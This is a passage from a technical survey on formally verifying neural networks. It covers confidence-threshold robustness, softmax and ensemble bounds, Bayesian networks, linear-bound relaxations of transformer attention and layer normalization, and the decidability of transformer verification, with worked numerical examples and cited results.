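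Athavale and colleagues tested it on four small networks with at most 50 neurons each. For a network that rates credit applicants, they found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances. A binary search located the threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds. The hardest case was fairness with respect to ethnicity in a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend. Marabou found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds, but the proof at 0.999 took 171 minutes. The counterexample's true confidence was 0.969, so the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the range in between is undecided.

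The other three networks passed the robustness test for thresholds above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds. When there are only two classes and the threshold is this close to 0.5, it is worth checking whether the network ever changes its answer. Every two-class prediction has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of exactly 0.5 excludes only ties, and a network could pass only if it gave the same answer throughout each connected region.

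### One polytope per threshold

The 35 segments are unnecessary if the threshold is known in advance. The sigmoid is increasing, so the threshold can be converted once, using the formula for L. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) does this and uses the necessary test as its premise. For each class and threshold, the high-confidence region lies inside a single polytope with one linear condition per rival class.

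The "error" here is the distance from the threshold down to the lowest confidence that passes. For n classes it is

τ − τ / (τ(2 − n) + n − 1).

With five classes this is 0.208 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.029 at 0.99, and it approaches zero as the threshold approaches one. Teuber and colleagues prove that its maximum over all thresholds of at least one half equals the first term of the 2024 error bound. Both methods start from the same bounds on log-sum-exp, but the older one always allows for the worst-case error, while the newer one allows only for the error at the given threshold.

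Their application is equivalence between a reference network and a smaller version made by pruning, which removes weights. The property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires the two networks to choose the same class wherever the reference network's confidence is at least δ (here a confidence threshold, not the sigmoid error). At a confidence of 0.9, the logit of the reference network's top class leads every rival's by at least 2.197. If the verifier can show that pruning changes no margin by more than 2, the pruned network must choose the same class. Without the confidence premise, the original lead could be close to zero, and the same bound would not be enough to prove that the classes match.

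The tool, VeryDiff, obtains such bounds by tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it certified 77 queries, against 18 for α,β-CROWN. On queries that both tools solved, it was a median of about 325 times faster. This comparison measures the whole tool, including its difference tracking, so it does not show how much the simpler softmax test contributed. Some of the guarantees were very narrow, since for three networks both tools could prove equivalence only at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷.

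*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) applies the polytope test to global robustness. It also proposes a weaker, symmetric property, which requires two nearby inputs to have the same class only if both confidences are above the threshold. For example, a two-class network that maps an input x to the logits x and 0 has a confidence above 0.75 when x is above 1.099 or below −1.099. These regions are 2.197 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The original, asymmetric property fails, because 1.1 and −0.4 are within 1.5 of each other and get different classes, and the confidence at 1.1 is above 0.75. The weaker property may be enough for a system that discards low-confidence answers, because a change from a high-confidence "dog" to a low-confidence "cat" then leads to a review instead of a wrong decision.

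The experiments compared their tool, TwoSafe, with the 2024 method, with a limit of two hours per problem. They used the particle classifier (80 ReLUs, five classes), an aircraft collision-avoidance network (300 ReLUs, five classes) and a network that recognizes human activities from sensor data (500 ReLUs, six classes).

| Network | ε | Threshold | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | 2024 method, asymmetric |
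|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s | false counterexample |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s | false counterexample |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s | timeout |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s | timeout |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s | out of memory |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s | out of memory |

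The false counterexamples result from a coarse softmax approximation. Athavale and colleagues put the older method's error at up to 0.40 for five outputs, though the 2024 formula gives about 0.34 with the sigmoid error included. The timeouts and memory failures are due more to the search than to the softmax. For the aircraft network, higher thresholds shortened the search considerably because they leave less of the input space to verify.

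Some work on global robustness does not use confidence. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that a chosen raw output change by at most a fixed amount between any two nearby inputs, and they evaluate their tool on 817 such problems. This suits a controller whose output is a physical action. For a classifier, such a bound on every logit also implies a confidence threshold. If no logit changes by more than 1, no margin between two logits changes by more than 2, so every prediction with a confidence above sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.881 keeps its class.

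### When the confidence is badly calibrated

Confidence need not match accuracy, so a proof about confidence may give little information about correctness. A property can also hold only because its premise is never met. For example, a network whose confidence never reaches 0.8 satisfies every property that begins "whenever the confidence is at least 0.8", no matter how erratic its predicted classes are.

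Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024, but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that reducing calibration error is a separate field of research. For equivalence, Teuber and colleagues answer more specifically that the user already trusts the reference network, including its confidence, and only the pruned network is in question. This is convincing if the user has grounds for that trust over the whole verified region. Calibration measures compare average confidence with accuracy on a dataset, but the proofs also cover inputs unlike any in that dataset.

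The benchmarks of Afzal and colleagues include both underconfident and overconfident networks. The digit networks gave every image a confidence below 57%, and gave one correctly classified 7 only 23%, so relaxed robustness at 80% may be a very weak requirement for them. The traffic-sign networks gave every original image a confidence of 100% and their mistakes nearly as much, so no threshold helped. Before relying on a proof with a confidence premise, it helps to count how many ordinary test inputs satisfy the premise.

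A guarantee about a rule that the system applies holds even if the confidence is poorly calibrated. If the deployed program answers only when its computed confidence is at least 0.9, a proof that assumes this threshold is met covers every answer the program gives.

A proof that uses the linear tests still holds after recalibration, but for a different confidence threshold. Suppose a verifier has shown that Q holds whenever the top class leads every rival by at least 2.197, which covers all confidences of 0.9 and above. If the developer then divides the logits by a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.75 requires a lead of 1.099 in the scaled logits, or 2.197 in the original ones, so the same proof now covers all confidences of 0.75 and above. The same scaling weakens a proven lower bound on confidence. With ten classes, leads of at least 4.394 in the original logits guarantee a confidence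 of 0.9 before the scaling but only 0.5 after it.

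## Properties that combine several probabilities

Suppose the animal classifier controls a gate that should open for dogs. Opening the gate has a penalty of 0 for a dog, 1 for a cat and 10 for a horse. Keeping it shut has a penalty of 2 for a dog and 0 for the others. The system chooses the action with the lower expected penalty, which is the sum of the penalties weighted by the class probabilities. With probabilities of 0.665 for dog, 0.245 for cat and 0.090 for horse, the expected penalty is 1.145 for opening and 1.330 for staying shut, so the gate opens.

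### Decisions by expected cost

Let d_i be the amount by which action b costs more than action a when the true class is i. Action a has the lower expected cost when the sum of d_i·p_i is positive. All the p_i share one positive denominator, so this is equivalent to

d_1·exp(z_1) + … + d_C·exp(z_C) > 0.

The division disappears but the exponentials remain. The gate opens when

2·exp(z_dog) > exp(z_cat) + 10·exp(z_horse),

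which is 14.778 > 12.718 for the logits 2, 1 and 0. If a perturbation raises the cat logit to 1.9, the right-hand side becomes 16.686 and the gate stays shut, although "dog" is still the most probable class. Temperature scaling can change the decision too: at T = 2, the original logits also leave the gate shut.

Applying the costs directly to the logits does not work. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the "cost" is 1 for opening and 4 for staying shut. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises these values to 111 and 24, which reverses the choice.

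Some cost comparisons are easier than they look. If only two of the d_i are nonzero and they have opposite signs, the condition is a bound on the odds, which is linear in the logits. The gate has a single term on the left, and taking logarithms gives

z_dog + ln 2 > ln(exp(z_cat) + exp(z_horse + ln 10)).

This is a confidence threshold of one half for a network whose dog and horse logits have been shifted by constants. The developer can fold the shifts into the last layer and use the two linear tests for confidence. The sufficient test requires the original dog logit to be at least the cat logit and to exceed the horse logit by at least 2.303. The logits 2, 1 and 0 fail this test even though they open the gate.

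With several terms on each side, the condition compares two log-sum-exps, and in general neither the region where it holds nor its complement is convex. Linear tests on the logarithms of the terms can still settle some cases. If the left side has m terms and the right side has n, the condition holds when the largest logarithm on the left exceeds the largest on the right by at least ln n, and it fails when the largest on the right exceeds the largest on the left by more than ln m. Where these tests are too coarse, the softmax has to stay in the network file and the verifier has to bound it.

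### Ensembles that average probabilities

A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is usually the average of their softmax probabilities, as in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, and *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Each network's softmax has its own denominator, so the denominators do not cancel, even when the property concerns only which class is predicted.

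Take three members and two classes, A and B:

| Member | Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Average | +1.333 | 0.365 |

Averaging the logits gives A, with a probability of sigmoid(1.333) = 0.791, while averaging the probabilities gives B. A larger logit gap for the first member would raise the average logit gap without limit, but it would hardly change the average probability because that member's probability is already almost one. A majority vote can also give a different result from averaging the probabilities. With gaps of +10, −0.1 and −0.1, two members prefer B, but the average probability of A is 0.650.

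For an ensemble of two members and two classes, averaging logits and averaging probabilities always predict the same class, because sigmoid(g_1) + sigmoid(g_2) is above one exactly when g_1 + g_2 is positive, where g_i is the difference between member i's two logits. With more members or more classes, the two methods can predict different classes.

Some ensembles average logits instead of probabilities. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) reports doing so with five networks. Such an ensemble is one larger network with a linear last layer, so a verifier can drop its softmax as before. Anyone verifying an ensemble should check in the code whether it averages logits or probabilities.

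Proving that an average of probabilities keeps the same top class sometimes takes little computation. If every ensemble member gives class t the highest probability throughout the perturbation box, then the average does too, and ordinary margin proofs for the members are enough. The converse is false, because the ensemble can still predict t throughout the box even if each member errs somewhere in it, provided that the other members outweigh the error at that point.

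*CEAR* (2026) certifies a weighted ensemble by randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting predictions. The method obtains a radius within which the predicted class stays the same. This guarantee is for the smoothed ensemble, and it holds only with high probability because the method estimates probabilities from samples.

### Scores of predictive uncertainty

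A developer may want to know how bad the whole set of probabilities can become under perturbation. Two common scores compare the probabilities with the true class y, and lower is better for both:

negative log-likelihood = −ln p_y,

Brier score = (1 − p_y)² + the sum of p_k² over all other classes k.

If the animal is a dog, the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a negative log-likelihood of 0.408 and a Brier score of 0.180. If the horse's probability were added to the cat's, the negative log-likelihood would stay the same and the Brier score would rise to 0.224.

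For a single network, an upper limit s on the negative log-likelihood is equivalent to the confidence threshold p_y ≥ exp(−s). For an ensemble, this score depends on one probability from each member, but bounds on the members' scores can still be used to bound it. *JUCAL* includes the standard argument that the ensemble's score is at most the average of its members' scores. *Position* (2026), a paper on representing uncertainty, writes the logarithm of the averaged probability as a log-sum-exp over the members. It follows that, with M equally weighted members, the ensemble's score is at most ln M above that of its best member. If A is the true class in the three-member example, the ensemble scores 1.008, and the two upper bounds are 2.032 (the average of the members' scores) and 1.099 (the best member's score plus ln 3). A verifier can use whichever bound is lower.

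Wei and colleagues bounded both scores for ensembles of five networks, and knew of no earlier work on verifying the robustness of deep ensembles. For each of the first 100 test images, they set up one convex optimization problem containing all five networks, which share the same perturbed input. They relaxed the ReLUs to triangles and enclosed the softmax between either linear bounds from earlier work or new, curved ones. For the negative log-likelihood, the solver minimizes the average probability of the true class. The Brier score is convex in the probabilities, which makes its maximum hard to find, so they replaced each square p² with the chord (l + u)p − lu, which is an upper bound when p lies between l and u.

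The scores below are averages over the test images. "Attack" is the worst score that a gradient-based search found, and the last two columns are proven upper bounds on the worst score.

| Ensemble | Score | ε | Unperturbed | Attack | Linear bounds | Best curved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | Log-likelihood | 2/256 | 0.105 | 0.202 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| Digits, small | Log-likelihood | 4/256 | 0.105 | 0.407 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
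| Digits, small | Brier | 4/256 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.417 | 0.403 |
| Digits, large | Log-likelihood | 4/256 | 0.0150 | 0.0252 | 0.0339 | 0.0326 |
| CIFAR-10 | Log-likelihood | 2/256 | 1.538 | – | 2.118 | 2.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier | 2/256 | 0.690 | – | 0.971 | 0.917 |

The curved bounds were only slightly tighter throughout. For the small digit ensemble at ε = 4/256, they closed about 11% of the gap between the linear bound on the log-likelihood score and the attack. The rest of the gap may come from the relaxed ReLUs, the remaining slack in the softmax bounds or inputs that the attack missed. The curved bounds, computed with a general-purpose solver, took about 92 seconds per digit image, compared with 11 for the linear bounds. Bounding each ensemble member separately cut this to about 43 seconds but raised the bound from 0.690 to 0.712, because each member could then have its own worst input.

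These are early results on very small networks. Each member of the small digit ensemble has only 20 hidden neurons, and the CIFAR-10 members classify between 28% and 43% of the test images correctly. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten classes has a Brier score of 0.9, and even the best CIFAR-10 bound in the table does not rule out a score worse than this.

Later work handled much larger networks by changing both the guarantee and the score. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, use randomized smoothing to certify that the predicted class stays the same and to bound its confidence. Their Brier score compares this confidence with 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The score is therefore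 worst when confidence is as low as possible on correct predictions and as high as possible on wrong ones. They computed this worst-case score for a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

Emde and colleagues also study calibration error, which combines confidences from many inputs. The usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If one correct and one wrong prediction both have a confidence of 0.5, they fall into the same bin and the error is zero. If the correct one drops to 0.45 and the wrong one rises to 0.55, they can land in different bins, and the error jumps to 0.55. Emde and colleagues write the search for the largest calibration error as a mixed-integer program but solve it only approximately, so the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. An attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary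 ImageNet network from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing its predicted classes.

### Random networks and functional Lagrangians

An ensemble can also have infinitely many members. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight follows a probability distribution, while Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons on every run. The prediction is the softmax averaged over this randomness. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify such networks and also allow random noise in the input. The adversary may choose the input, or the noise distribution from a given set, but not the random weights or the dropped neurons.

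A probabilistic specification puts a limit on a quantity computed from the resulting distribution of outputs. For an image unlike the training data, it might require the expected softmax of every class to stay below a threshold. Robustness for class t requires the expected value of softmax_j − softmax_t to be at most zero for every rival j. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round.)

For example, suppose a two-class network has the logit gap y = 4rx, where the adversary chooses x between 0 and 1, and dropout sets r to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The property to verify is that the probability of the first class, averaged over r, never exceeds 0.9. This is true because the average is highest at x = 1, where it is (0.5 + 0.982)/2 = 0.741. A verifier that uses the worst-case r instead of averaging gets a bound of 0.982, so it cannot prove the property.

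For any function λ, the expected value of sigmoid(y) splits into two parts:

E[sigmoid(y)] = E[sigmoid(y) − λ(y)] + E[λ(y)].

The first part is at most the maximum of sigmoid(y) − λ(y) over all y from 0 to 4. The second is at most its maximum over x. The sum of these two maxima is therefore a valid bound whatever λ is, and the verifier can look for a good one:

| Choice of λ(y) | Bound |
|---|---|
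| 0 | 0.982 |
| 0.105·y | 0.881 |
| sigmoid(y) | 0.741 |

The linear choice already proves the property. It works because E[y] is at most 2, although y itself can reach 4.

A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for violating a constraint. Here, the constraints require the distribution of activations after a layer to match what that layer produces from the distribution before it. Matching two distributions requires a penalty for every possible activation value, so the multiplier is a function, hence the name "functional Lagrangian". A deep network has one such function per layer, and the bound becomes a sum of separate maximizations. Berrada and colleagues prove that any choice of functions gives a valid bound and that, for expected values, the best choice makes the bound exact. Finding that choice is intractable in general, so they mostly use linear functions and tune the coefficients by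 gradient descent.

The softmax appears only in the last maximization, where the verifier maximizes a weighted sum of the probabilities minus a linear function of the logits. The weights can select one class, compare two classes or contain the cost differences from the gate example. Berrada and colleagues solve this step exactly over a box of logits by enumerating 3^C cases, where C is the number of classes. This is feasible for ten classes, which give 59,049 cases, but not for 1,000.

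For a Bayesian digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the method raised the share of images certified at ε = 0.025 from 60.2% to 74.6%. Bound propagation took 16 seconds, and the method added about 520 more. Another test measured how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from images of other classes under attack, on a scale where random guessing gives 50%. For the largest dropout network, the guaranteed value rose from 0% to 29.5%, which is still below random guessing. The value under an actual attack was 67.4%.

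The method also needs every random quantity to have a limited range, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the Gaussian weight distributions at three standard deviations. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, object that a network has so many weights that at least one will usually fall outside this range. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, they calculate that the truncated distribution contains only 0.1% of the original probability. The guarantee holds only for a system that samples from the truncated distribution.

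Adams and colleagues keep the full distribution and bound the expected softmax by working backwards through the layers. On digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, they certified an average perturbation of 0.0032, compared with 0.0016 for the functional Lagrangian, which did slightly better on convolutional networks. Their method also covers finite ensembles and can handle unequal misclassification costs by adding weights to the final comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also bounds the averaged probabilities and derives the decision from them, a property it calls "decision robustness".

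### Sorting a property

For a single network, it helps to write each comparison as the condition that a weighted sum of exponentials of the logits is positive, and then to look at the signs of the weights.

| Form | How to recognize it | Examples | What to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One positive and one negative weight | Predicted class, top-k set, odds | Logit margins, without the softmax |
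| Threshold | One weight of one sign, several of the other | Confidence, the gate, log-likelihood of one network | The two linear tests, after any shift of the logits |
| Several probabilities | Several weights of each sign, products of probabilities, or several softmaxes | Many cost decisions, Brier score, averaged ensembles | Bounds on the exponentials or the softmax |

It is worth trying to prove a stronger linear property, for example that every ensemble member keeps the same class, before using the methods in the last row.

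## Which parts of attention are nonlinear, and what each replacement removes

At a classifier's output, a verifier can often drop the softmax because the property depends only on the order of the logits. Dropping it inside attention would change the network, because the next step multiplies the weights by the value vectors. In the earlier example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 and the values 10, 0 and −10 gave an output of 5.75. If we knew only the order of the three weights, the output could be anything from 0 to 10.

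### One row of attention

For a token with query q, a row of attention over K tokens has three steps:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

o = w_1·v_1 + … + w_K·v_K

The queries, keys and values are affine functions of the layer's input, but each score is a sum of d products whose factors both depend on that input. Softmax then normalizes the scores with an exponential and a division, and the last step multiplies the resulting weights by the values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying transformers and coined the term "cross-nonlinearity" for multiplying or dividing two quantities that both vary, which feed-forward networks don't do. On a sentence of 32 tokens, a single attention head with vectors of length d = 64 performs 131,072 such multiplications, half for the scores and half for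 the outputs.

Each weight rises with its own score and falls with the others, but the output has no such fixed direction. Its slope with respect to the score s_j is

w_j·(v_j − o),

so raising a score pulls the output towards that token's value. In the example, raising the second score lowers the output because the second value, 0, is below the current average of 5.75. If the second value were 8, the output would be 7.71 and raising the same score would increase it. When the values also vary, the verifier may not know which way a score pushes.

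Monotonicity gives exact bounds on each separate weight. If every score in the example can move by 0.5 in either direction, the first weight lies between 0.422 and 0.844 and the third between 0.035 and 0.212. Combining these intervals puts the output between 2.10 and 8.09, but its true range is 2.67 to 8.02. The combined bounds are too wide because they allow the first weight to be at its minimum while the third is at its maximum, which would require the second score to be both high and low.

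### One perturbed token

Many of the products are easier than they look if the perturbation affects only one token, such as one word of a sentence. Call it token p. In the first layer, the query, key and value of every other token are constants. The K² scores then fall into three groups:

| Score | Number | Dependence on token p |
|---|---|---|
| Neither query nor key from token p | (K − 1)² | constant |
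| Query or key from token p, but not both | 2(K − 1) | linear |
| Query and key both from token p | 1 | quadratic |

In the row of any other token, only the score against token p varies. If L is the log-sum-exp of the constant scores and c is the average of the constant values under their softmax weights, the row's output is

o = (1 − w)·c + w·v_p, with w = sigmoid(s_p − L).

The softmax reduces to one sigmoid, and the only remaining product of two varying quantities is w·v_p. If token 2 is the perturbed token in the numerical example, then L = 2.127, c = 7.616 and w = 0.245, which again gives 5.75. The row of token p itself is harder to handle because its query enters every score, so all K weights need the full softmax.

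For the 32-token sentence, the number of multiplications with two varying factors falls from 131,072 to 2,112, but only in the first layer. Every output row contains the term w·v_p, so after one attention layer every token depends on the perturbation. In the second layer all queries, keys and values vary, and all 131,072 products have two varying factors again. When a whole image is perturbed, every patch varies, so an image transformer gets no reduction even in the first layer.

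Shi and colleagues measured how quickly guarantees weaken with depth by perturbing one word vector at a time in Yelp reviews. The average certified radius fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. The average distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changed the label stayed between 1.0 and 1.1, so the models did not become noticeably more fragile. The comparison covers ten test sentences per model and does not separate the looseness caused by the products from looseness caused by other sources, which also accumulates with depth.

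### Four planes around a product

A verifier that works with linear bounds has to enclose each product between planes. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The product (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy that is linear in x and y. The other three corners of the rectangle give three more bounds:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

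xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

These are the McCormick planes. Together they enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the product over the rectangle. For a query entry q between 1 and 3 and a key entry k between 0 and 2, they are:

| q | k | True product | Lower: k | Lower: 2q + 3k − 6 | Upper: 2q + k − 2 | Upper: 3k |
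|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each plane is exact at three corners and off by 4, the rectangle's area, at the fourth. With both lower planes or both upper planes, the largest error is a quarter of the area, at the centre.

Shi and colleagues use one plane on each side, in this example k and 2q + k − 2, which keeps the amount of computation per product constant. They handle the division in softmax the same way, by enclosing the reciprocal of the denominator between two lines and then bounding its product with the numerator. Liu and colleagues point out that the plane from the opposite corner is sometimes better, but that carrying both planes through the network makes the number of planes grow exponentially. The next section describes how Liu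 and colleagues choose between the two.

The errors add up over a dot product. Suppose the vectors have length 64 and every query and key entry has a range of width 0.2. At the centre of the ranges, each product is off by 0.01, the sum by 0.64 and the score, after division by √64, by 0.08. Halving all the widths cuts the score's error to 0.02, so splitting the input box can help. As with the exponential, no finite number of splits makes the planes exact everywhere.

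### Replacing the softmax

Several replacements avoid the exponential. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all scores and cuts off negative results:

w_j = max(s_j − t, 0),

where t is the number that makes the weights sum to one. The scores 2, 1.5 and 0 give t = 1.25 and the weights 0.75, 0.25 and 0. As long as the same two tokens keep positive weights, the first weight is (1 + s_1 − s_2)/2, which is linear in the scores plus a constant. Sparsemax is therefore piecewise linear in the scores. So is ReLU attention in the version that replaces each exponential by ReLU(s_j) and divides by the number of tokens.

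*A piecewise-linear normalization does not by itself make attention piecewise linear.* Its input scores are sums of products, and its output weights multiply the values. In each region where sparsemax is linear, the first layer's output is in general a cubic polynomial in the input, because each score contributes two factors of the input and each value contributes a third.

A toy attention layer with two tokens illustrates this. One token is a number x between 0 and 1, and the other is fixed at 0. Token x serves as its own query, key and value, so the two scores in its row are x² and 0.

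| Normalization | Weight on token x | Output | Output at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1/(1 + exp(−x²)) | x/(1 + exp(−x²)) | 0.281 |
| Sparsemax | (1 + x²)/2 | (x + x³)/2 | 0.3125 |
| ReLU, divided by 2 | x²/2 | x³/2 | 0.0625 |
| Hard attention | 1 for x above 0 | x | 0.5 |
| Linear attention, normalized | (x + 1)/(x + 2) | x(x + 1)/(x + 2) | 0.3 |
| Linear attention, unnormalized | (x + 1)² | x(x + 1)² | 1.125 |

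(The linear-attention rows transform each query and key by adding 1.) Only hard attention gives a straight line.

Hard attention achieves this by giving the winning token a weight of 1 and every other token 0, so the value step becomes a selection. A solver can encode a selection exactly. If a is 0 or 1 and a value v lies between l and u, the McCormick planes for y = a·v are

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and v − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l·(1 − a).

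The constraints force y = v when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The products in the scores remain, because token 1 scores higher than token 2 when q·(k_1 − k_2) is positive, and both q and k_1 − k_2 may vary. The output is linear in the values while the same token has the highest score, but the boundary where the top-scoring token changes can be curved, and the output may jump there.

Linear attention uses the dot product of the transformed query and key, φ(q) and φ(k_j), directly as the weight. It still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (2023) distinguishes normalized and unnormalized versions, and the normalized one also keeps a division by the sum of the weights. Computing the sums over keys and values first makes linear attention fast on long inputs, but it only reorders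 the multiplications and does not remove them.

The query-key products disappear only if the attention scores are no longer computed from queries and keys. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this with "program heads", whose attention pattern comes from a fixed program that reads token identities and positions. The pattern is constant for a given text, so the value step is linear.

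| Attention | Query times key | Normalization | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | product | exponential and division | product |
| Sparsemax | product | piecewise linear | product |
| ReLU, divided by row length | product | piecewise linear | product |
| Hard | product, inside comparisons | choice of the largest score | selection |
| Linear, normalized | product of transformed vectors | division | product |
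| Linear, unnormalized | product of transformed vectors | none | product |
| Program head, fixed text | none | none | linear |

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore encodes a sparsemax transformer exactly as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints (MIQCP), not a MILP.

Somani gives a rough idea of how much the query-key products add to the encoding. For a small circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark, the encoding needed an average of about 66,000 assertions per connection with sparsemax attention and 31,000 with program heads. The two circuits have different connections, so only the averages per connection are comparable.

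### Layer normalization

Transformers normally contain another division. Layer normalization acts on each token's vector x separately and, as *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) writes it, computes

γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, c is a small positive constant and γ and β are learned. The common variant RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root of the average squared entry. In both, the divisor depends on the input.

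When the variance is small, the division turns small input changes into large output changes. With c = 0.00001, γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalization maps (0.01, −0.01) to about (0.95, −0.95). Swapping the two entries changes each input by 0.02 and each output by 1.9. Because layer normalization never mixes tokens, it doesn't affect the counts for a single perturbed token. But if it comes before the first attention layer, the scores in the "linear" group are linear only in the normalized vector.

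The simplest substitute for layer normalization omits the division by the standard deviation and keeps γ·(x − μ) + β, which is affine. Shi and colleagues trained their models this way and report tighter bounds with comparable accuracy. Liao and colleagues adopted the same variant.

Somani tried two other substitutes in models the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. BandNorm, a piecewise-linear operator that limits the total positive and negative deviation from the mean, was the best trainable replacement tested from scratch, but it worsened the loss more than sparsemax or a piecewise-linear activation function did. Gradually removing all 25 instances of layer normalization after training raised the loss much less, by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

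BandNorm was also hard to verify. In a small retrained model, the robustness check returned "unknown" for 64 of 128 inputs on each of two tasks, even at a perturbation of 0.001, because the perturbation could cross into another linear piece. The check found no wrong decisions. A version without normalization passed at every tested size up to 0.01. These perturbations act on the vector just before the output, so they do not pass through the attention layers.

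### Decidability and complexity

For a fixed number of tokens and exact real arithmetic, sparsemax, ReLU and hard attention need only addition, multiplication and comparisons, since division and square roots can be rewritten as multiplications. The same is true of linear attention if its transformation is piecewise linear. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* recalls that real arithmetic with these operations is decidable, so a verification algorithm exists, but general procedures are far too slow for large networks. Softmax adds the exponential, and whether real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable is Tarski's open question. If it is, verification of softmax transformers of fixed length is decidable as well.

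Most theoretical work on transformers concerns words of any length rather than perturbations of one input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer accepts at least one word. Many verification tasks include this problem. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only messages in which a value follows every key requires showing that it accepts no message that breaks this rule.

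No algorithm can decide whether a given hard-attention transformer with sufficiently expressive scores and position information accepts at least one word. The proof turns any set of tiles with matching rules into a transformer that accepts exactly the words describing a valid tiling, and no algorithm can decide whether such a tiling exists. The result still holds if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the length of the word.

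Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. The first is a limit n on the length of the word, which lets an algorithm guess a word and run the transformer on it. The problem is NP-complete if the size of the task grows with n itself. It is NEXPTIME-complete, roughly "guess and check in exponential time", if n is written in binary, where a few digits can represent a very large length. The second restriction is arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. If the position information also repeats, any accepted word above a certain length contains a part that can be cut out without changing the answer. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hard attention. With arbitrary position information, the problem remains decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard.

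The undecidability and hardness proofs rely on hard attention, and the 2024 paper left open whether they extend to softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that two softmax attention layers are enough for undecidability, even without position information or masking. Such a transformer can test polynomial inequalities in the number of times each token occurs, and no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The construction needs only equal attention scores, which give every token the weight 1/K. Sparsemax gives the same weights for equal scores, so the problem remains undecidable with sparsemax.

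Limited precision does not make verification easy either. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies hard attention that always selects a single token and may ignore earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any word, or whether two of them accept the same words, is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. These problems are hard because a small transformer can check a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest word it accepts may be doubly exponentially long.

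These lower bounds for unlimited length rule out a complete verifier for every property of every transformer on inputs of any length, but none of them applies directly to a robustness query with 32 tokens and a small perturbation box.

### What a proof about a replacement covers

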